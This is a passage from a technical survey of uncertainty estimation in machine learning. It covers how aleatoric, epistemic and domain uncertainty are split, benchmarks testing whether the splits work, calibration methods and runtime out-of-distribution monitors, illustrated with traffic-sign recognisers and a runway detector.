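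Brando and colleagues also suggest what it means when one term dominates across a whole problem. If aleatoric uncertainty dominates, this indicates that the inputs omit something relevant, and a single best guess would hide important information. If epistemic uncertainty dominates, the family of models may be too restrictive or biased. If domain uncertainty dominates, the conditions in use probably differ from those in training. For the car, these findings would suggest adding another sensor, trying a different network and checking where the cars are driving, respectively.

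Researchers agree more on the algebra than on what to call its terms. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) starts from the same product, p(y | x) · p(x), but calls the second factor "epistemic". It also describes a common rule in which a model declines to answer if that factor indicates too much uncertainty, and otherwise picks a class. A car using this rule would reject an odd-looking image but still guess at smeared digits if wet lenses were common in its training data. An engineer who took "epistemic" to mean disagreement within an ensemble would build a different system from the same rule.

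### Does the joint distribution represent everything?

In *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando make a stronger claim for the three-part formula. They argue that only the joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y | D), where D is the training data, coherently represents all the uncertainty. Like earlier researchers, they find that entropy-based measures do poorly on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, mainly because the epistemic and aleatoric parts are hard to separate. They conclude that the analysis must include a model of the inputs, p(x | D).

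There is a good case for the extra term because the entropy split is conditional on the input. If every model in an ensemble confidently makes the same mistake on an unusual image, the split shows no uncertainty. A separate model of the inputs can still flag the image as unusual.

The product alone doesn't give engineers enough information to choose a remedy. Suppose they scale the domain factor so that a typical image scores 1. A typical image whose label has a 50% probability then gets a product of 0.5, but an image half as typical whose label is almost certain also gets about 0.5. A better sensor might help with the first image and more training data with the second, so the engineers need to keep both factors as well as their product. The domain factor is also hard to estimate for images because they have thousands of pixels, which Smith and Gal give as a reason to use the classifier's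 uncertainty instead.

Brando and colleagues' earlier formula also treats measurement noise in the inputs as negligible. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) gives this noise its own term, the difference between the model's output for the input it received and its output for the input it should have received. For the wet lens, that is the difference between the readings with and without the water. The 2024 formula also has separate terms for errors in the training labels, the model's approximation error and irreducible noise.

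### Distributional uncertainty

*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) had already proposed a different third term, distributional uncertainty, for uncertainty caused by distribution shift. Malinin and Gales wanted to separate it because it calls for its own response, such as collecting data from the new conditions.

An ordinary classifier outputs one list of class probabilities, μ. Malinin and Gales's "prior network" outputs a distribution over possible lists, so it can also express how firmly it holds the probabilities. Their formula is

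P(y | x∗, D) = ∬ p(y | μ) · p(μ | x∗, θ) · p(θ | D) dμ dθ,

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The three factors represent data (aleatoric), distributional and model uncertainty.

The network represents the middle factor with a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number for each class. Dividing a class's number by the total gives its average probability, and a larger total means less doubt about the probabilities. With two classes, (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give an average of 50/50. But (50, 50) indicates near certainty that the odds are even, as with a familiar kind of smeared sign, while (1, 1) makes every split from 0/100 to 100/0 equally plausible.

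The entropy split works here too, with the spread of μ in place of disagreement between members. The distributional part of the 1-bit total is less than 0.01 for (50, 50) and 0.28 for (1, 1). The second figure is small for a state of complete ignorance because most of the equally plausible predictions, such as 60/40, are themselves uncertain. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, interprets such a flat spread as both kinds of uncertainty at once. Purely epistemic uncertainty would instead put the weight near the extremes, as with the members at 99/1 and 1/99.

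Malinin and Gales also used differential entropy, which is greatest when the Dirichlet distribution is flat. In one experiment, they added heavy noise to images of handwritten digits and tested whether a network could distinguish them from characters from other alphabets. They scored each measure by how often it ranked an unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a familiar one, so chance would score 50%. With noise, the score for an ordinary network's entropy fell from 98.8% to 58.4%, while the prior network's differential entropy fell only from 100% to 99.8%.

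A drawback of this method is that developers need examples of unfamiliar inputs to train the network to give flat outputs on them. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the true range of unfamiliar inputs is unknown, and suggest generating artificial examples or using another dataset. A recogniser trained with American signs as its unfamiliar examples may not give a flat output for a decorative blue board.

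Distributional and domain uncertainty both concern inputs unlike the training data, but they are different quantities. Brando and colleagues' domain factor describes the image alone and can be calculated without a classifier. Malinin and Gales's term is part of the classifier's prediction and describes uncertainty about the label. Their formula does not include the probability of the image. They note that the usual Bayesian approach counts distributional uncertainty as part of model uncertainty, and a follow-up paper, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), treats it as another name for epistemic uncertainty.

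### Error that remains with perfect data

Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that two terms are too few for all the quantities researchers want to distinguish. *Where Does Prediction Error Come From When the Data Is Perfect?* (2026) identifies five sources of error that remain even with large random samples from the conditions in which the model will be used. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, divide epistemic uncertainty into four parts, which overlap with those five sources.

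| Source of error | Name in the five-part split | Name in Haußmann and colleagues | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same input can have different correct answers | Aleatoric variability | Aleatoric | More informative inputs |
| Poorly chosen concepts or categories | Concept-induced inflation | No separate term | Redefine what the model predicts |
| No model in the chosen family fits | Hypothesis class misspecification | Model bias | A richer family of models |
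| Training misses the best model even with unlimited data | Asymptotic estimator bias | No separate term | A different training method |
| Training runs on the same data end differently | No separate term | Training variability | Steadier training; an ensemble |
| The sample is finite | Finite-sample error | Data variability | More examples |
| Conditions in use differ from training | Excluded by assumption | Domain shift | New data; recalibration |

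Concept-induced inflation, the least familiar entry, presumably covers cases such as a single label used for two signs that mean different things to drivers. More photographs would not help in such cases.

The table clarifies the limits of ensemble disagreement. If the members learned from the same images and differ only in their random starting points, their disagreement directly measures training variability. Engineers would have to train members on different sets of images to see the effect of the finite sample. Disagreement may not reveal misspecification at all. For example, straight lines fitted to a curve converge on the same wrong line as data accumulate. This weakens Brando and colleagues' suggestion that high epistemic uncertainty indicates a restrictive family of models, because such a family can produce very little disagreement when there is enough data.

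Haußmann and colleagues describe their split as conceptual and note that its parts are not strictly separable. For example, more images may also make training steadier. Both lists are most useful as reminders of what to check before collecting more data.

### The four signs in the formulas

The table below gives the pattern that the three-part formula would lead an engineer to expect for each sign.

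| Sign | Domain | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| American diamond (unseen) | High, unless it looks too much like a German sign | High if the members disagree; low if they share a mistake | Low |
| Snowy sign at dusk (under-represented) | High | Often high | Low, since a person can read it |
| Wet lens (degraded) | High if such images were rare in training | Low if they were common | High |
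| Stickers (manipulated) | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern | No fixed pattern |

The diamond's real meaning is not among the 43 classes, so all five networks might confidently predict "priority road". Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would then all be close to zero, and only the domain factor could indicate a problem.

Rare inputs can raise both the domain and epistemic terms. If the training set has few snowy images, p(x∗ | X) is small for a snowy image, and many different models remain compatible with the data, so their answers may diverge. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* describes methods that measure epistemic uncertainty by an input's distance from the training examples or by how sparse those examples are around it. Adding such a score to a domain score would count the same shortage of data twice. Rarity doesn't always raise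 both terms, though. In Brando and colleagues' plot, the sparse region raised only the domain term.

The formulas also don't define a boundary between an unseen scenario and an under-represented case. The domain factor falls gradually as examples become fewer, so the developers have to decide when a case is rare enough to count as new.

No term isolates manipulation because none represents the intention behind an image. The aleatoric and epistemic parts are particularly easy for an attacker to distort. As Smith and Gal point out, mutual information (the epistemic part) cannot exceed the total entropy, and an attacker who raises the probability of a wrong class usually lowers that total. If the stickers make all five recognisers give "speed limit 80" a probability of 99% and "stop" the other 1%, the total is 0.08 bits, and the epistemic part cannot exceed that.

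Schweighofer and colleagues found that the best uncertainty measure for detecting an attack depends on the type of attack. They altered images to fool one network in an ensemble and tested which measures could distinguish the altered images from the originals. After a simple one-step attack, that network's entropy tended to rise, and total and aleatoric measures worked best. After an attack that refined the image over many steps, its entropy tended to fall below its level on the original images, and epistemic measures worked best. A monitor tuned to one of these patterns could miss attacks that produce the other.

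Tampering with the training data affects every factor, because all of them depend on X. If someone adds images of stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit 80" to the training set, such images become more familiar and the networks become more likely to agree on the wrong label. A successful attack may therefore lower both domain and epistemic uncertainty.

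## Do the separated numbers measure what their names say?

The formulas are exact, but their inputs come from a few trained networks, so they don't guarantee that the "aleatoric" part measures noise or that the "epistemic" part measures ignorance. Researchers check this by comparing the two numbers with each other and with independent evidence of what made an image hard.

### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

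Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the first broad comparison in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplementing nineteen methods and testing them on thirteen tasks, such as spotting wrong answers and detecting unfamiliar images. They used ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures in ten classes.

Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions for each image, as an ensemble does, so the entropy split applies to them. The researchers ranked the images by the epistemic part of the split and by the aleatoric part, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. On ImageNet the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. If developers sent the images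 with the highest epistemic scores to a labelling team and those with the highest aleatoric scores to a camera team, both teams would receive largely the same images.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so the networks have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this overlap accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary single network and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal representation of an image is from those of the training images. The distance was the best score for detecting images that the researchers had corrupted. It was unrelated to how much people disagreed about an image's label, while nearly every other method's score had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with that disagreement.

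This pair is promising but not ready to use. The researchers fitted the distance score using corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. The distance score also did not help tell right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images. The test is flawed too, because corruptions such as blur hide information as well as making an image less familiar, so a score that detects them may be responding to either effect.

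In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) cite a result in which aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar images about as well as epistemic ones did, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones did. This makes the names look almost interchangeable. They conclude that an exact split is impossible.

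### When a high correlation is correct

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that a correlation between the estimates does not prove that the split has failed. If a car's winter images are blurrier and rarer than its summer ones, both true uncertainties are higher in winter, so accurate estimates of them must correlate. A low correlation is also little evidence that the split has worked, because the outputs of two independent random number generators would have a low correlation too.

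De Jong and colleagues require each estimate to follow its own cause of uncertainty (consistency) and not respond to the other cause (orthogonality). Checking consistency alone is not enough, because total uncertainty rises with both noise and ignorance. A method could report the total under both names and pass both consistency checks.

They test this with two experiments. In the first, they retrain a model on between 1% and 100% of its training data. The epistemic estimate should fall as the data increase, while the aleatoric estimate stays level. In the second, they randomly swap between 0% and 100% of the training labels. Now the aleatoric estimate should rise and the epistemic one should stay level. In each experiment they correlate the average estimates with the model's error rate, and they combine the four results into an "uncertainty disentanglement error":

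UDE = ¼ (|r(a, noise) − 1| + |r(e, size) − 1| + |r(a, size)| + |r(e, noise)|)

Here r(a, noise) is the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the error rate as label noise changes, and the other terms are defined the same way. A perfect method scores 0. A method that used total uncertainty for both estimates would score about 0.5, because all four correlations would be close to 1.

Across four small datasets, ensembles averaged 0.43 with the entropy split and 0.59 with a rival split that uses the variance of the network's raw outputs. The entropy split was mostly consistent but not orthogonal. On ImageNet, an ensemble trained from scratch scored 0.25, and the absolute values of its four correlations show where the error came from.

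| Estimate | As the amount of data changes | As label noise changes |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 0.97 (ideal 1) | 0.02 (ideal 0) |
| Aleatoric | 0.95 (ideal 0) | 1.00 (ideal 1) |

The epistemic estimate passed both tests. The aleatoric estimate followed the noise but changed almost as regularly with the amount of data, so developers could not treat it as a fixed lower limit on the error rate.

When de Jong and colleagues adapted networks pretrained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10, the error was 0.55, compared with 0.33 for networks trained from scratch. An error of 0.55 is slightly worse than they would have got by reporting the total uncertainty as both numbers. This result is more worrying in practice because developers often start from pretrained networks to save time and data. It also complicates the comparison with Mucsányi and colleagues, who used pretrained networks for their ImageNet tests.

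The experiments also have weaknesses. They average over whole datasets, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good average does not guarantee a correct diagnosis of a single image. The second experiment also assumes that label noise leaves ignorance roughly unchanged, but a model learns less from noisy examples. For example, the average of n readings, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/n, so doubling σ² doubles the uncertainty about the true value unless n also doubles. An accurate epistemic estimate should therefore rise somewhat with the noise, and the metric would penalise that rise.

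### Estimates against a known truth

A more direct test needs data for which we know how uncertain the model should be. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) created such data in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, such as chemical measurements of wine, but generated the outputs from random functions with known noise. They could then calculate how many functions remained plausible given the training examples, and how much their predictions differed for a new input.

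Over 312 such tasks, the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had an average correlation of 0.42, while the estimates from an ordinary ensemble of networks had a correlation of 0.36. All but one of the listed methods came within about 0.15 of the true correlation. This supports de Jong and colleagues, although the tasks involved predicting quantities from tables, not classifying images.

The methods with the least excess correlation were not the most accurate. The rank correlation between the estimates and the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Most methods also missed the error caused by a badly fitting model, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. When Wizgall and colleagues counted that error as epistemic, the estimates looked considerably more entangled.

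For images, researchers can use many people's labels as a stand-in for the truth. About fifty people labelled each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. If 30 say "cat" and 20 say "dog", a perfect model would predict 60% cat and 40% dog. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) used these labels to calculate each model's unavoidable error on an image and its excess error, called regret. The two had a correlation of 0.87. Much of the correlation between the separated numbers on CIFAR-10 may therefore have been real, rather than a failure to separate them.

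This weakens the case against the split, but it does little to support the split. If the images fall in nearly the same order for both causes, a single score is enough for almost every purpose, and the dataset can't be used to test whether a second score is useful. Paplhám and colleagues found two datasets, one of pigs and one of trees, on which the orders clearly differed. They measured how close a method could come to the best possible choice of images to reject, given limits on both error and regret. Compared with a method's best single estimate, the best weighted sum of its two estimates typically reduced the shortfall by only 4% on one dataset and 9% on the other. Current methods therefore gained little from the split, even on the datasets where it could have helped most.

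### More quantities than words

All these tests require definitions of "aleatoric" and "epistemic", but Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use each word for several different quantities. "Aleatoric" may refer to randomness in the training data, randomness in the evaluation data, the average entropy of an ensemble's members, or the entropy that would remain in the predictions after unlimited training. "Epistemic" may refer to uncertainty about the model's parameters, disagreement among the ensemble's members, or the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring. The quantities that share a name can coincide in special cases but generally differ, so a method can estimate one well and another badly.

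They propose starting from a decision instead. The decision-maker states how bad each action would be in each situation. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action:

h(p) = minimum over actions a of Σ p(z) · loss(a, z),

where p(z) is the probability the model gives to each possible truth z. Suppose the smeared sign reads 80 with probability 60% and 30 with probability 40%. Driving at 80 costs 10 if the limit is 30, and driving at 30 costs 1 if the limit is 80. The expected losses are 4 and 0.6, so the car should slow down, and its uncertainty is 0.6. With a squared-error loss, the same definition gives the variance. With a logarithmic penalty on the predicted probabilities, it gives the entropy. The choice between these measures then follows from the decision and is no longer a matter of taste.

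The reducible part is the amount by which new data would lower h on average, so it depends on which data the developers plan to collect. A map that always has the right limit would remove the whole 0.6, while another thousand photographs taken through wet lenses would remove nothing. In principle, the irreducible part is what remains after unlimited data. Nobody has that much, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction from a realistic amount. This estimate still requires a model to simulate data it has not seen, and the simulation may be poor.

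The epistemic part of the entropy split can differ from the uncertainty that more data would remove. If a model treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely (a flat Dirichlet distribution), the epistemic part is 0.28 bits of the 1-bit total. This figure is an average over all the coins the model considers possible, so it is wrong for almost any particular coin. Enough tosses would remove the whole bit if the coin has two heads, but none of it if the coin is fair.

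The epistemic part can still be useful for choosing data. A developer deciding which images to label next needs a reasonable ranking, not an accurate forecast of the effect of unlimited data. The epistemic part also estimates how much the next label will reveal about the model's parameters. In simulations by Bickford Smith and colleagues, it estimated this short-run gain more accurately than the long-run gain from unlimited data. In their tests of data selection, it also led to better models than total entropy did, even though total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run gain. Total entropy can be high even when more data would add no information, as with further tosses of a coin already known to be fair.

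### Calibrating both parts together

Some recent methods keep the two estimates but correct their sizes. Ordinary temperature scaling cannot do this properly because it uses one constant, which makes every prediction more confident or every prediction less confident. If an ensemble is underconfident about blurred signs and overconfident about unfamiliar ones, adjusting the constant to reduce one error increases the other.

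*JUCAL* uses two. If fₘ is a member's raw output for an image and f̄ is the average over the members, the corrected output is

[f̄ + c₂ · (fₘ − f̄)] / c₁.

The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature, which mainly adjusts the aleatoric part, while c₂ scales the members' disagreement. A program tries many pairs on held-out data and keeps the pair that gives the correct labels the highest overall probability.

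Suppose c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 2. If two members both give the smeared sign 60% for "30", their predictions do not change, because there is no disagreement to stretch. For the American diamond, one member gives "priority road" 95% and the other gives it 50%, with the rest on one other class, so their average is 73%. Stretching the disagreement moves them to 99% and 19%, and the average falls to 59%, which makes the diamond slightly more doubtful than the smeared sign. With two classes, a single temperature applied to the averages could never reverse the order of the two signs.

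On six text classification tasks, the method improved the standard measure of fit by up to 15%. It also reduced the number of labels a prediction had to list to include the right one, usually with 99% reliability, by up to 20%. A corrected ensemble of five models often outperformed a temperature-scaled ensemble of fifty, while needing about a tenth of the compute to run. The results also gave some evidence that the names are accurate. When the training data grew from 10% to the full set, the epistemic part of the fifty-model ensembles fell on all six tasks, while the aleatoric part usually showed no systematic decline. This matches de Jong and colleagues' first experiment, but the comparison did not vary the noise.

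*CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to predicted quantities. Its interval extends from the best guess by γ₁ times the aleatoric estimate plus γ₂ times the epistemic estimate. On 17 datasets, the intervals covered the intended share of outcomes and were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those of two baselines that each used only one kind of uncertainty. Azizi and colleagues suggest using the ratio of the two weighted terms as a diagnosis, since more data should help if the epistemic term is much larger.

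That reading holds only if both estimates are reliable, as Azizi and colleagues note. The program picks the weights that make the combined interval fit best, so a large weight on one kind of uncertainty may only be compensating for a poor estimate of the other. The same applies to *JUCAL*. Both methods calibrate the total uncertainty, which can be well calibrated even when its parts are badly labelled.

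### Training the parts separately

Other researchers try to make the parts independent from the start. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) gives a text classifier two extra outputs with separate parameters. One predicts how far the model's answer will be from the correct label, and the other predicts how much people disagree about the label. The two scores had a correlation of 0.05 to 0.08 on five datasets, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods.

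Part of that drop came from training, which penalized correlated scores. Without the penalty, the correlation on one dataset was still only 0.12 to 0.23. The better evidence is that each score correlated with what it was meant to measure. On a set of restaurant reviews, the aleatoric score correlated at 0.74 with human disagreement, against 0.41 for an ensemble. The epistemic score improved less, correlating at 0.35 with actual errors, against 0.28.

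This approach requires extra labelling. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested a related design and found that the aleatoric score follows human disagreement only if the training data record that disagreement.

Estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately can produce nearly uncorrelated scores, but it does not always do so. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), a study of tracking objects in video, reports correlations below 0.1 between its two scores. Its epistemic score also fell from 0.57 to 0.24 between the smallest and largest versions of a detector, as it should if larger models have less epistemic uncertainty. But *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) also used distinct methods for the two parts, and the two scores from one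 of its models had a rank correlation of 0.91.

Repeated labels can also support a guarantee. Consider all the images for which a recogniser gives 60% to "30" and 40% to "80". If each image is truly ambiguous in that proportion, two independent labels will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If every image has a definite answer that the recogniser has failed to learn, the two labels will always agree. One label per image can't distinguish these cases, because 60% of the labels are "30" in both. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) uses this kind of information to guarantee that the aleatoric estimate matches the true average over the images that receive the same prediction. The amount of data it needs grows with the number of classes raised to the power of the number of labels per image. For 43 sign classes and two labels, that factor is 1,849.

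### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose the German developers store 1,000 doubtful images, half with snow on the sign and half with water on the lens, and their scores sort 70% of each group correctly. The labelling team then receives 150 wet-lens images with unreadable digits, from which the network can learn nothing useful. The hardware team receives 150 snowy images and may look for a fault in a working camera. Those snowy images, which were the scarce ones, are then missing from the training set.

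In driving, de Jong and colleagues would ask a person about an object that is visible but unfamiliar, and take a new picture when the camera cannot see the object. A system that confuses the two cases waits for a clearer picture of an unfamiliar American sign that was already clear, or asks a remote operator to read digits that are not in the image.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested a similar scheme on 500 questions. Their system trusts an answer if both scores are low, collects data if only the epistemic score is high, sends the question for human review if only the aleatoric score is high, and abstains if both are high. A standard method put 79% of the questions into "trust" or "abstain", leaving few for data collection or human review. The separated scores spread the questions almost evenly over the four groups. This even spread is weak evidence because about half the questions counted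 as high on each score, so two columns of random numbers would have produced it too.

Answers were right about 80% of the time when the separated epistemic score was low and 63% when it was high, while accuracy was almost the same whether the aleatoric score was high or low. So the two scores did carry different information. But the answers sent for human review were right 83% of the time, compared with 76% for the trusted ones, so reviewers would have spent their time on the group that needed the fewest corrections.

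### What a better test would vary

A test for the sign recogniser would have to vary the number of training images that show a given kind of sign independently of how much of the sign the camera can see. Accurate estimates should then give this pattern.

| | Common in training | Rare in training |
|---|---|---|
| Digits clear | Both low | Only epistemic high |
| Digits hidden | Only aleatoric high | Both high |

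The last cell is a problem for the entropy split in particular. The split's aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to the total, which cannot exceed the entropy of an even spread over the classes. If every member spreads its prediction evenly, the aleatoric part alone reaches that maximum, so the epistemic part must be zero, however little the members have learned about the sign.

The developers would also need to vary the two factors independently. If only the common signs appear behind water in the training set, a wet image of a rare sign is unfamiliar both because the sign is rare and because the model has never seen that sign behind water, so each kind of sign needs the same share of wet images. Several people should label every test image to show which ones are truly unreadable. The developers should include pretrained networks in the test if the car will use one, and report results for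 individual images as well as averages. They should also try both remedies on each group, adding training images in one trial and a second sensor in another, and measure which reduces the errors.

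## How can a system notice and handle situations it has never seen?

Even a test like that would contain only signs that the developers had thought to photograph. On the road, a car also passes objects that nobody photographed, and the recogniser gives each of them one of its 43 labels. A runtime monitor, which checks during use whether the output is reliable, has to catch these labels. Its designers first have to decide what counts as a situation the system has never seen.

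### Outside the domain, outside the data, or simply wrong

Safety engineers and machine learning researchers have developed monitors largely separately, for problems that are easy to confuse. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three such problems in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. An input may lie outside the operational design domain. It may lie inside that domain but be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Or the model may get an input wrong even though it lies inside the domain and resembles the training data.

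*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates similar gaps with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within that domain, but the model may not learn it from a handful of training images. The finished model may not cover another sign because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. The manufacturer could keep the car out of China, collect more images of the rare sign, and train the network differently to cover the third sign.

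In practice, the boundaries are unclear. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the domain because developers should collect data to match the domain, but only 64% of the training images in their own study did. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, asks whether a new combination of familiar features, such as fog, low sun and a dirty sign, is out-of-distribution if the model handles it well. An unfamiliar image can also be harmless. Hodge and colleagues cite a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, but a general-purpose detector may raise an alarm.

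### How the detectors work

The simplest monitors check known context, such as the car's position from GPS or the weather from a rain sensor. Engineers can write the limits as explicit rules and verify them, but the rules cover only the limits somebody listed.

Other monitors examine the image before it reaches the network. For example, they may calculate its brightness and raise an alarm if the image is brighter or darker than nearly all those in the training set.

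Output-based detectors reuse the scores that the recogniser already produces, so they need almost no extra computing. They reject an image if its highest softmax score is too low or the entropy of its scores is too high.

Feature-based detectors use the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, called features. During development, engineers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary within classes. For a new image with features f, the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class is

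(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c),

and the monitor uses the distance to the nearest class. A deviation counts for more if the feature usually varies little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. Being off by 5 adds 25 to the squared distance for the first feature, but only 0.25 for the second.

Density models estimate how probable the image itself is, which is the domain factor in Brando and colleagues' formula. One type, the normalizing flow, learns a reversible function that turns training images into noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. If it turns image x into noise z, then

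log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|.

The last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around x. The monitor rejects images with a low p(x).

Dario and colleagues would reserve the name "out-of-distribution monitor" for methods that use only the input. If a detector uses the network's features or outputs, an alarm may mean that the image was strange or that the network misread an ordinary one. By this definition, most published out-of-distribution detectors actually detect likely errors. They may be adequate for deciding whether to trust the network's label, but they are a poor guide to which images the developers should collect.

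### Three monitors on a runway

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. After removing images outside the domain, they trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, because images of the same runway are so alike that using the same runways for training and testing would have made the test too easy.

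The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, including whether it was between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway. The distribution monitor checked each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges. The model monitor recorded the range of the network's last-layer values on correct training detections and rejected new detections whose values fell outside that range.

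The table gives the results as percentages of all test images. The last column is the error rate among images the monitors accepted, calculated from the other columns.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
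| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together the monitors roughly halved the missed errors. The combined gain nearly equals the sum of the separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But the three monitors rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have cut the missed errors to 12.0%, so most of the improvement came from using the network less often. The network was wrong on 22% of the images that the domain monitor rejected, barely more than its average across all images, and on 38% of those that the model monitor rejected.

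This comparison is a little unfair to the domain monitor, which is also meant to keep the system within the conditions it was designed for. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

A second test used images with added noise, fog, blur or brightness. Under medium defocus blur, the distribution monitor rejected every image, so it missed no errors but also rejected the 58% of images that the network had handled correctly. Under medium frosted blur, the network failed on 39% of images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of these failures. It rejected 19% of the images, the same share as in the ordinary test, so this blur apparently left the four measured properties within their usual ranges. Dario and colleagues chose a simple monitor for illustration, and a more elaborate one might do better.

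### SafeML and the last hundred images

A change in conditions is easier to recognise from many images than from one. SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares a batch of recent inputs with the training data. During development, engineers store an empirical cumulative distribution function for each feature and class, which gives the share of training images at or below any given value. On the road, SafeML collects recent images in a buffer, calculates the same functions for them and measures how far they are from the stored ones.

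The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two such functions. If 20% of the training images are darker than a certain level and 65% of the recent ones are, the distance is at least 0.45. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the functions, so it also reflects how far the values have moved. If the distance is below a threshold, the system accepts the recogniser's labels. If it is slightly above, the system can gather more images, and if it is far above, the system can call a human operator.

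The original method did not specify how large the buffer should be or where to set the threshold. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, calculate the number of inputs needed to detect a difference of the expected size. In a driving simulator they needed 91 inputs, which they increased to 120, or four seconds of video. Their initial threshold is the distance between the training data and the test examples that the model got wrong. They then raise it in small steps and compare correct with false alarms.

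SafeML was also tested on the German traffic sign benchmark. The network was right 99.73% of the time, which left too few errors to study, so one class of sign was excluded and accuracy fell to 97.5%. With a suitable threshold, SafeML's distances completely separated groups of correctly classified images from groups of misclassified ones, most of which belonged to the excluded class. Results were weaker in the simulator, where a model classified driving styles. The balance between correct and false alarms was much worse for the "dangerous" style than for the "moderate" one.

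The traffic-sign result is encouraging, but it compared groups of images that were all classified correctly with groups that were all misclassified, and a car's buffer will usually contain a mixture. In a buffer of 120 images, a single strange one changes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance by less than 0.01. SafeML might therefore detect that the car has crossed a border or entered a snowstorm, but it would miss a single decorative blue board.

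Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes how to convert the distance into an estimate of uncertainty. The researchers added blur and fog to images of German traffic signs, formed 1,500 batches of 50 images, and fitted a curve relating each batch's distance to its error rate. Ten batches of traffic signs then scored between 0 and 0.11, while ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1.00. The gap was smaller for a person detector trained on everyday photographs. Such photographs scored at most 0.15, while street scenes from another dataset scored 0.43 to 0.47. Fog and house numbers both raise the score, so a high score could mean either a degraded view or a new scene.

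According to *Q-SafeML* (2025), SafeML is one of the few such techniques cited in DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on machine learning uncertainty. Choosing the threshold remains difficult.

### Why strange inputs get through

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors have a deeper problem than badly chosen thresholds. A network that learns to tell cats from dogs only needs features that separate the two, and an aeroplane may share some of those features. In one test, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would score 50%.

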